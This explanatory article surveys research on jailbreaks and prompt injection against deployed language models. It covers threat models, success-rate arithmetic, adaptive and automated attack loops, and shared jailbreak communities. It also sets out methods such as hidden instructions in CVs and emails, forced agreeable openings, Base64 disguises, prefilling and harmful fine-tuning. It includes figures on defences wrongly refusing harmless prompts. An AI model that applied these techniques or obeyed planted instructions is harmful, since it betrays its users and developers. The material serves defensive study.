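# Why adversarial users keep finding new ways to manipulate deployed AI systems, and why training data alone cannot close the gap

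## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the claim about training data

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. An adversarial user deliberately tries to make a deployed model do something its developer or its other users do not want. This user can reword a refused request, put it inside a story or write it in a cipher, and can keep trying as often as the service allows. Developers collect the attempts that succeed and train the next model on them, but people then find new ones. Security researchers and AI developers disagree about whether more training data of this kind could ever end the problem.

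### How a language model becomes a product

Developers build a chat product in layers. The first and largest is language training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. After this stage, the model will continue a recipe whether it is for soup or poison. Safety training then teaches it which requests to refuse and how to behave. Both stages change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

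Two more layers, the system prompt and classifiers, sit outside the model's weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the company running the product places before every conversation and can rewrite in an afternoon. A classifier is a separate model that judges whether to block an input or an output. Classifiers miss some harmful content and block some legitimate requests. A legitimate request that the system refuses or blocks is called a false positive.

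Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has fixed these layers at different speeds. In June 2026 it reported weaknesses in some areas of child safety, which it had largely addressed by updating the system prompt of its website, claude.ai; fixes in training would have to wait for later models. A month later Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than when testers used the model without a system prompt. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article on the site DeepLearning.AI, describes a larger difference in safeguards between two models in one release. Anthropic did not design Claude Mythos 5 to be "safe for general use" and offered it first to selected partners, while Claude Fable 5, the public version, has extra layers of precaution. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, a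 September 2026 commentary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic had widened the safety margin of its classifiers as the models' hacking skills grew, and was still working to reduce the false positives they produce.

When a product refuses a request, any of several layers may be responsible. A claim about training data mainly concerns one of them, the model's weights.

### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to swear. A user asks for a swear word, gets a refusal, and then asks the model to write lines for an angry sailor in a play. If those lines contain swearing, the user has jailbroken the model. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests.

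*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on jailbreaks, puts the same idea formally. Let $M$ be a model after safety training and $P_{\text{harm}}$ a prompt that it would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to get a new prompt, $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$, and the attack succeeds if

$$\text{Judge}(M(P_j), P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}.$$

The judge, a person or another program, compares the model's answer with the original request, not the disguised one, because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. In the example, the judge ignores the play and checks only whether the user got a swear word.

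In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, so that the model acts against the user's interests. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter never sees the line, but the model reads it and may follow it.

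The model may obey because the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV arrive as one run of text. In an SQL injection, a similar attack on older software, an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the field as a command. David C points out that a language model has no such separation between data and commands, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark some text as data and train the model to give it less authority, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

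Sources define these terms differently. Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", applies it in his ongoing blog series *Prompt injection* (2025) wherever an application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. By that definition, a user who gets a translation app to talk like a pirate has committed a prompt injection, though no third party is involved. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, calls this direct injection, because the user overrides the developer, and calls the CV kind indirect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by victim. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, for instance to steal private data, delete files or send emails in the user's name.

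Sorting the attacks by victim is more useful for a question about training data, because the two kinds look so different. A jailbreak usually contains something forbidden, while an injected instruction may be ordinary. Willison's example is an email that tells a personal assistant program to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger's address. He warns that a detector trained on known jailbreaks could catch every one of them and still miss this email. He concedes that the categories overlap, since an attacker can use an injection to deliver a jailbreak, or a jailbreak technique to break a defence against injections.

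### What the attacker can see and know

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they know and can see, and what resources they have. A developer who calls a system robust without giving a threat model has not said which attackers it can resist. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, specifies its threat model explicitly. The attacker sends a single text prompt, reads the single response, cannot see the weights or the system prompt, and wants content that violates a published safety standard. The threat model excludes conversations over several turns, images, and models that use tools.

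Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the weights, can observe the model's internal states and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, and can also run it without the system prompt or the classifiers. An attacker with access to output scores cannot see the model's internal states, but receives with each reply the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, and so can see when an attempt almost worked. An attacker with text-only access sees just the reply, like an ordinary visitor to a chat website.

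The levels of access are less separate than they sound. *From Models to Services* reports that researchers have optimised attacks on open models and then used them on closed ones. In one case, these attacks worked 86.6% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of the time against GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, but full access to one model can still partly substitute for access to another. Services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) also give an attacker a way to change the model itself, according to the same survey.

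An attacker's knowledge of a defence is separate from their access. Security engineers follow a principle, dating back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a defence must hold even when the attacker knows its design. Designs leak, companies publish them, and a patient attacker can infer a good deal by probing, so a defence that depends on secrecy will probably not last. Nasr and colleagues adopt the principle and also grant the attacker a large computing budget, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that some defences may be secure because breaking them takes more computation than anybody has. A defence that can be broken in a few days on rented graphics chips is not secure in this sense.

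### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and the success rate

A static attack set is a fixed list of known attacks that a developer can use for training or testing. The MLCommons benchmark is one example. Maple and colleagues applied previously published or reported jailbreak techniques to 264 plainly hazardous prompts, then sent the original and disguised versions to eight open-weight models. Across the eleven attacks in the final results, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the original prompts to 18.65% for the disguised ones.

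Maple and colleagues keep the disguised prompts secret because a developer could train on them and raise a model's score without making it more robust in general. Their results hint at a similar problem. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when given the plain requests. They list several possible reasons, including that a model may refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for. Such a model has learned to recognize known disguises, and it may also refuse harmless requests that use them.

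An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on how the defence responds. Both people and programs can do this. Developers try to find weaknesses before attackers do by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission. Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than the fixed attacks used in static testing. Nasr and colleagues used them to break 12 published defences, for most of which the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

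Studies define attack success rate differently. Maple and colleagues compute it as the share of responses under attack that violate the standard. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many studies instead count goals, where a goal is one forbidden request that the attacker may try many times. If exactly one of 50 tries works for each of 100 forbidden requests, the success rate is 2% of attempts and 100% of goals.

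The arithmetic favours persistence. If a single try works with probability $p$, and tries are independent, then at least one of $K$ tries works with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ this comes to 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison, criticized by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one jailbreak method was scored on its best result out of 392 responses and its rival on one response per request. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%. In their own experiment on Llama 2, an older open-weight model, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated undisguised requests 50 times with the randomness of the output turned up, which succeeded on 83% of the requests.

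The judge is another source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. But the judge undercounts successes on one system and overcounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how many tries the attacker had, what counted as success and who decided.

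### The claim and its rival

The claim that training data alone cannot close the gap has three versions, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that no list of past attacks covers future ones. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks paired with the correct response, and in its simplest form the attacks come from a fixed set. David C observes that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack so that it avoids a filter for known bad phrases. That is surely right about filters, but training is more flexible than a list of phrases. A model trained on many rephrased attacks may well recognise a new rephrasing, though how far this ability extends is an empirical question.

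A stronger version of the claim is that training on fresh attacks is not enough either. In robust optimisation, a program searches for attacks on the current model, the developer trains the model on the attacks it finds, and the search repeats on the updated model throughout training. This keeps the examples up to date, but according to the claim some attacks still work, because the search covers only a small part of the possible inputs and a different attacker may search another part.

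The strongest version of the claim is that no number of training examples can teach a model to judge some requests from their text, because the right answer depends on a fact the text leaves out. An apprentice locksmith and a burglar could ask about the weak points of a common door lock in exactly the same words. Such a request is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Willison's sales figures example raises the same difficulty, since the sentence is a normal request if the user typed it and an attack if a stranger sent it.

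Each version of the claim calls for a different remedy. If only static lists of attacks fail, developers can search for new attacks more thoroughly and train on those. If the text of some requests doesn't show whether they are harmful, even a model that recognizes every disguised attack would still help some malicious users, so developers need to know who is asking or who wrote the text.

The opposing view is that better generalisation could shrink the gap until it no longer matters. Nasr and colleagues, who disagree, say much defensive work rests on the hope that "training on a diverse set of attacks will generalize to unseen ones". Someone who holds the opposing view can accept that a few attacks will always work, as long as they are so rare, so hard to find or so weak that they do little damage. Recent figures give this view some support. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based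 prompt injection* (2026) reports that injections against Claude Opus 5 working in a web browser succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the preceding model, Opus 4.8. OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

The browser figure comes from Anthropic's own software, so layers other than training may have contributed to it. Whether an attack success rate is low enough also depends on the standard applied. Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in application security because a motivated attacker will find any remaining way through. By that standard, 2.0% after 15 attempts is still a failure, but someone who considers how much harm those attacks would do and how much effort they would take might call it good enough for many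 uses.

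## How attackers learn from refused attempts

An adversarial user whose request is refused can try again or use the reply to write a better attempt. If attackers only retry, a developer can use the success rate of a single attempt to estimate how many attempts it will take to get past the model. If attackers learn from refusals, they will succeed sooner than that estimate, and how much sooner depends partly on what information the refusals reveal.

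### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each one by sending it to the system and judging the response, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next batch. People do this without thinking of it as an algorithm. They try a wording, notice that the model gave a hedged answer instead of refusing outright, and change only the part that seemed to cause trouble.

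Programs run the loop in several ways. Gradient methods use the model's internals to decide which tokens to swap, but they are still unreliable on language models because small changes in wording can shift their behaviour unpredictably. The evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues built works on ordinary text. One language model rewrites earlier candidate attacks, another scores the target's reply from 1 to 10, and a database keeps the best candidates of several different types so the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

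In their reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model gets five tries per session and receives the reply and a score after each. A training algorithm compares many sessions and adjusts the model's weights, so the attacker improves both within a session and from one session to the next. Against one defence, a detector built around a secret key, its early attempts all failed with low scores. Partway through training, it found a few that partly evaded the detector and quickly refined them into a working attack. Against other defences, its scores rose more gradually.

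### What a reply gives away

An attacker who learns only whether an attempt worked has very little information to guide the next one. All failures look alike, and Nasr and colleagues note that the search then becomes essentially random. If 999 attempts in 1,000 fail, the outcome of one more attempt provides about 0.01 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

Attackers usually learn more from a written refusal. Models often identify the disallowed part of a request or offer a harmless alternative, so the attacker can change that part and leave the rest alone.

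Attackers learn even more from partial answers. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied an online game where players try to get a secret password out of a chatbot. Some players ask for a rhyme, a definition or a single letter. The chatbot is told not to reveal the password, but it might not treat a rhyme as revealing it, and a player can often guess the word from a few such hints.

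Some detectors return a number, such as their confidence that an input is an attack, so the attacker can tell which failed attempts came closest. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program these confidence scores when they tested detectors. Hiding the scores probably helps less than a developer might hope, because an attacker can have another model grade the text of each reply, as the search program also did. But a score the attacker devises can rise without the attack getting closer to success. In one experiment, the attacking model found that it could raise its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text and had little to do with beating the defence.

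A block notice helps an attacker tell whether the model or a separate filter stopped the request. Filters outside the model generally replace the answer with a fixed message, which looks different from a refusal the model writes itself. If the notice appears after the model has started to answer, the attacker also learns that only the filter blocked the request. A developer could make all refusals look the same, but then legitimate users wouldn't know what to change either.

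### The arithmetic of repetition

The repetition formula from the previous section, $1-(1-p)^n$ for $n$ tries, favours even an attacker who learns nothing from the replies. For $p = 0.1\%$ and 1,000 tries it gives

$$1 - (0.999)^{1000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

Turned round, the formula gives the number of tries an attacker needs for a chosen chance $q$ of at least one success:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{p}.$$

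If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, an attacker needs about $1/p$ tries for a 63% chance of at least one success, and about $3/p$ for a 95% chance. If better safety training cuts $p$ from 0.1% to 0.01%, the attacker needs about 10,000 tries instead of 1,000 for the same 63% chance. That helps if each try costs money or risks a ban, but not much if a script can send 10,000 requests overnight.

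Attackers rarely send the same prompt every time, and different prompts have different chances. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If the $i$-th prompt has elicitation probability $p_i$, then the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

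Jones and colleagues found that many prompts which a model nearly always refuses, including jailbreaks that seem not to work, still have a small chance of producing a harmful response. Most of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest chance, and that highest chance is likely to rise as someone samples more prompts. The rise was regular enough that the researchers could use 900 prompts to estimate the highest probability among 90,000, to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests.

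The attackers in that study do not adapt. But an attacker could try 1,000 prompts at random, find the one that works best, and send only that one from then on. This is a crude form of learning that does not require understanding why the prompt works.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and attackers may succeed less often if it is false. Suppose that half of all forbidden requests succeed 0.2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 0.1% per try, but an attacker who tries each request 1,000 times now succeeds on only 43% of them instead of 63%, because retrying doesn't help with requests that the model always refuses.

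### Do attackers learn or only retry?

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set language models against each other in 21 scenarios. In one, the defender decides whether to accept a scientific paper whose review scores are too low, and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal to try to get it accepted. In another, the attacker tries to extract a previous user's password from the context of the defender, a coding assistant. Each battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends as soon as the attacker succeeds. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, the replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defender starts every round with no memory, as a chatbot might if the attacker kept opening new conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for 945 battles in total. Stronger models have since succeeded all three.

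Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% to 1% of battles, depending on the defender. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The full paper revises down the range of 8.3% to 19.0% given in the abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. A broader definition of a leaked secret raises the total from 108 successes to 152.

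Blind repetition could produce most of the rise from 1% to 17%, so the rise doesn't prove that the attackers learned. An attack with a 1% chance of success, repeated independently 15 times, has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. Against Gemini, attackers won 3 of 315 battles in the first round. Repetition alone would raise that success rate to 13.4%, not far below the observed 16.8%. Nobody beat Opus or GPT-5.4 in the first round, but no successes in 315 battles is still consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%, which would be enough to explain the results against those models too.

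The timing of the successes is a little more informative. The attackers won 108 of 13,189 rounds, or 0.82%. The table compares their record with that of a hypothetical attacker who has a constant 0.82% chance of winning each round.

| Rounds allowed | Battles won, out of 945 | Expected at a constant 0.82% per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 35 | 23 |
| 5 | 48 | 38 |
| 10 | 85 | 75 |
| 15 | 108 | 110 |

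The totals at 15 rounds match because the 0.82% was calculated from the same battles, so only the round-by-round results are informative. The real attackers did worse than the hypothetical one in the first round, then won about 1.7% of the battles still running in each of the next two, as one would expect if they used the first reply. Their rate then fell below 1% again, perhaps because the easiest battles were already over. However, the attackers may have started cautiously, which would explain the early jump even if they learned nothing from the first reply.

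In a separate experiment on three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues tested learning directly by comparing attackers that could see the history of the battle with attackers that could not. Both had up to 15 attempts. Attackers with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none of 36. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 experiments. In two of the 13 wins, the defender had approved code that the attacker had in fact repaired, but the difference is still large without them, at 11 to 0.

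This is good evidence that memory helps, but weaker evidence that attackers learn from refusals. The attackers without a history could not see their own earlier attempts either, so they may have sent much the same opening 15 times. Jain and colleagues did not test an attacker that remembered its attempts but not the replies, which would have separated the two effects. Work on longer conversations suggests a smaller benefit. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that refining prompts from feedback brought only moderate gains. Attackers probably learn from replies, but how much is still unclear.

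Part of the attacker's advantage comes from the defender's lack of memory. In another experiment on three scenarios, an Opus attacker won 31 of 54 battles against defenders with no memory, but only 17 of 54 against defenders that could remember earlier rounds.

Jain and colleagues also pooled the successes of the three attacking models. The pool held 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker found (up to 2.4 times in the ICML abstract). This is weak evidence that different models find different weaknesses, because the pool also used three times as many battles. Two inputs count as distinct unless their text is identical, so the pooled figures are just the sum of the three attackers' successes. One attacker with three times the battles might have done as well. Better evidence comes from a repeat of the paper-acceptance scenario with Gemini defending, in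 which each attacker fought 20 battles. As the attacker, Gemini won 15, Opus won 11 and GPT-5.4 won none. A developer who had tested only with GPT-5.4 would have missed the weakness.

### Counting attackers instead of attempts

If attackers keep coming back, the share of attempts that fail is a poor guide to how many attackers never succeed. Pfister and colleagues therefore measure whole sessions. Their threat model has three parties. The developer chooses a defence, attackers send a series of prompts and see the reply to each, and legitimate users send prompts that the defence may wrongly block. The attacker failure rate is the share of attacking sessions that end without a success, and attacks per exploit is the average number of prompts that successful attackers needed. For legitimate users, the session completion rate is the share of sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.

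The developer then chooses the defence that maximises

$$V = (1-\lambda)Q + \lambda R,$$

where $Q$ is security (for instance the attacker failure rate), $R$ is usefulness (for instance the session completion rate), and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usefulness. A defence that blocks everything has perfect security and no usefulness.

The data come from Gandalf, a password game that the security company Lakera has run since May 2023. Success is easy to judge because the player has to enter the right password. In October and November 2024, the company randomly assigned players to different models and defences, and collected about 279,000 prompts from some 15,000 people.

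When GPT-4 played a general chatbot with a one-sentence instruction to keep the password secret, 20% of attacking sessions failed, and successful players needed 4.7 prompts on average. With long instructions that described common tricks, 93% of sessions failed, and successful players needed about 34 prompts. The true effort was probably higher, because players who would have needed many more prompts had often given up. Some of the protection therefore came from people losing patience, which wouldn't limit an automated attack.

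The defences wrongly refused legitimate users far more often when their prompts looked suspicious. Pfister and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 ordinary prompts and on 60 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, such as questions about how ciphers work. With the long instructions, GPT-4 wrongly refused 0.2% of the ordinary prompts and 3.5% of the suspicious-looking ones. Adding a word filter and a second model to check each exchange raised these figures to 1.9% and 26.3%. Even when GPT-4 refused nothing, its typical answer was about 15% shorter under the long instructions than with no defence.

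A defence can also count flagged prompts across a session. Ending the session after three flagged prompts stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the defences that check one prompt at a time. It keeps the attacker from using each refusal to revise the next prompt, as long as they cannot open a new session.

All of this concerns one narrow task and models that are now old, and players risked nothing by failing. But the distinction between attempts and sessions applies much more widely.

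### Learning from other attackers

Attackers can start from jailbreak prompts that other people have shared. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 of these from Reddit, Discord, public datasets and websites for sharing prompts of all kinds, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, with nine prompts each on average. Until August 2023, most sharing took place on Reddit and Discord. From September, the prompt-sharing websites accounted for more than 75% of the jailbreaks.

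Together, these communities followed the same loop as a single attacker. Members proposed prompts and, on the site JailbreakChat, voted on how well each one worked, so newcomers could start with the best. One of the most effective prompts stayed online for over 240 days. Shared prompts could remain useful even after the developer responded to them. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rates of about 71% of the collected prompts fell below 10%. But Shen and colleagues raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 85.7% by changing a tenth of their words.

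How often a copied attack works depends on the model. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs word for word. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against, and in 12% of trials against the other two models. Transfer between models also depended heavily on the direction. Sequences that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had succeeded against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Someone who copies an attack will therefore often succeed against the same model, but against a different one may have only a starting point for a new search.

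### Automated attackers

Language models have made it quick and easy to search for attacks that work. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, a battle took under seven minutes on average, with no person involved. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues could send up to 800 queries per scenario but seldom needed that many. In prompt injection tests with no added defence, its median successful run took 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

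As a group, people were still the stronger attackers in that study. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with their search program on 29 scenarios. For every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because many people attempted each scenario and the program had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

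*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attacks on a set of challenges and finds that automated attacks succeeded more often on most of them. Automation did especially well on tasks that required systematic exploration, though people sometimes did better when a task required a new idea. The two studies can be reconciled, because a program may well beat a typical person while still missing attacks that somebody in a large crowd will find.

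The software around an attacking model matters too. Jain and colleagues also held an open competition in which teams wrote attacking and defending programs that all ran on the same small open-weight model. The best attacking program's success rate was 23 percentage points higher than the worst's, so an attacker can improve a good deal without a better model.

Safety training can also hinder attackers who use a model to write their attacks, because a model that refuses harmful requests may refuse this one too. Jain and colleagues list such refusals among the limits of their benchmark. Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem in their reinforcement learning attack by starting from a model without safety training.

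## Why safety training fails on unfamiliar inputs

Persistent attackers succeed only if the model has weaknesses to find. Many of them come from how developers train language models, and a few underlying weaknesses explain attacks that look quite different from one another.

### Helpfulness against refusal

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this weakness competing objectives. An attacker exploits it by writing a prompt that the model can refuse only by predicting text badly or failing to follow instructions.

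Suppose a user makes a forbidden request and tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The phrase is harmless, and training has taught the model to follow harmless instructions. Once the model has written the phrase, its language training favours answering over refusing, because people who have just agreed to something rarely decline in the next sentence. A related attack forbids the wording that refusals normally use, which makes other openings more likely.

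Wei and colleagues tested both attacks on 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 of them when told to begin by agreeing, and to 2 when told to begin with a plain greeting. It gave harmful answers to 8 when told not to use the usual wording of refusals, and to none when those rules were reversed to encourage apologies. The sample is small enough that the gap between 7 and 2 could be chance, but the gap between 8 and 0 probably isn't.

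Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will have the same problem, because the conflict comes from what developers train the model to do. The method behind GPT-4 rewards good answers but also penalises the model for drifting too far from the original language model or getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Those penalties keep the model fluent, but they also make safety only one of several training goals. This is a good argument that the conflict will persist, but it doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed. Developers can make them succeed less often if they accept more false positives, where the model refuses harmless requests.

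### Abilities that outrun safety training

Language training covers computer code, ciphers, dozens of languages and most styles of writing. Safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them ordinary requests. A model can therefore learn to follow an unusual kind of input without learning to refuse harmful requests in that form. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo could make little sense of requests in Base64, and 29 of its 32 replies were too confused to classify as harmful or safe. GPT-4 understood the requests better and gave harmful answers to 11. The more capable model was less safe on Base64 requests because it could read them. GPT-4 still struggled with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but Wei and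 colleagues expected later models might not.

Developers can train a model to resist a known disguise, but this may not help with the next one. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. It even refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play format. Yet an attacker who could choose among 28 attacks succeeded on all 32 requests against both Claude and GPT-4. On a further 317 requests, which the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best attacks worked 99% of the time on Claude and 96% on GPT-4.

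Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models, so their evidence about the cause is indirect. They also counted any relevant answer as a success, however poor, even though a disguise might confuse a model enough to spoil its answer. At Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of quality with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Tasks that needed reasoning suffered more than tasks that needed only recall. An attacker who jailbreaks a stronger model gets better answers, though these figures don't show that stronger models are easier to jailbreak.

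Attackers can also combine techniques for disguising a request. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that techniques that fail separately can work together because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, will not detect a harmful request written in it.

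### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The attack that asks for a cheerful opening suggests that a model's first words strongly affect the rest of its answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Llama 2 and Gemma, open-weight models from Meta and Google. They compared each chat model with its base model, which has had language training but no safety training.

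On 330 harmful requests, the Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. Language training alone had taught these models how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could make them look safe just by teaching them to begin with a refusal.

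To find out whether safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave the chat and base models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions one token at a time. At position $k$ in the answer, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$D_k = \sum_{w} \pi_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

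Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before position $k$, and $w$ runs over all possible next tokens. $D_k$ is zero if safety training has changed nothing at position $k$. In both pairs of models, $D_k$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

A little probability shows why it is a problem. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. Then

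$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose safety training cuts the first factor to one in a million and leaves the second unchanged. The harmful answer will almost never appear in normal use, and testers who only send requests and read replies will find nothing wrong. But an attacker who can supply the first token another way faces only the second factor, which training didn't change.

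Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the beginning of its answer, which is called prefilling, and some online services have allowed this too. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, the Llama 2 chat model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

Other attacks exploit the same weakness less directly. Many gradient-based attacks search for an input that makes the model likely to begin its answer agreeably. Turning up the randomness of the output sometimes makes the model skip its usual refusal, which may be why undisguised requests worked so often on Llama 2 when Chouldechova and colleagues repeated them 50 times. Fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of the answer most. Six training steps on a set of 100 harmful examples raised the Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

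Qi and colleagues think the shortcut arises because the training lacks examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own answers, doesn't supply such examples either, because a model that consistently opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening to abandon.

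To fix this, they wrote the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the Llama 2 chat model to refuse immediately. The other half, the training text began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

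| Attack on the Llama 2 chat model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text optimised with gradients and added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

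This result is some evidence that better training data can shrink the gap. The new examples contained no optimised text, yet they halved the success rate of the optimised attack, probably because that attack relies on the model continuing a response once it has started. They addressed a weakness that several attacks share, which a longer list of jailbreak prompts might not have done. However, the optimised attack still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, and the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

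Qi and colleagues reduced that last vulnerability by changing the fine-tuning procedure to resist large changes to the first five tokens. Harmful fine-tuning then succeeded 4.6% of the time instead of 88.9%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this procedure on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one.

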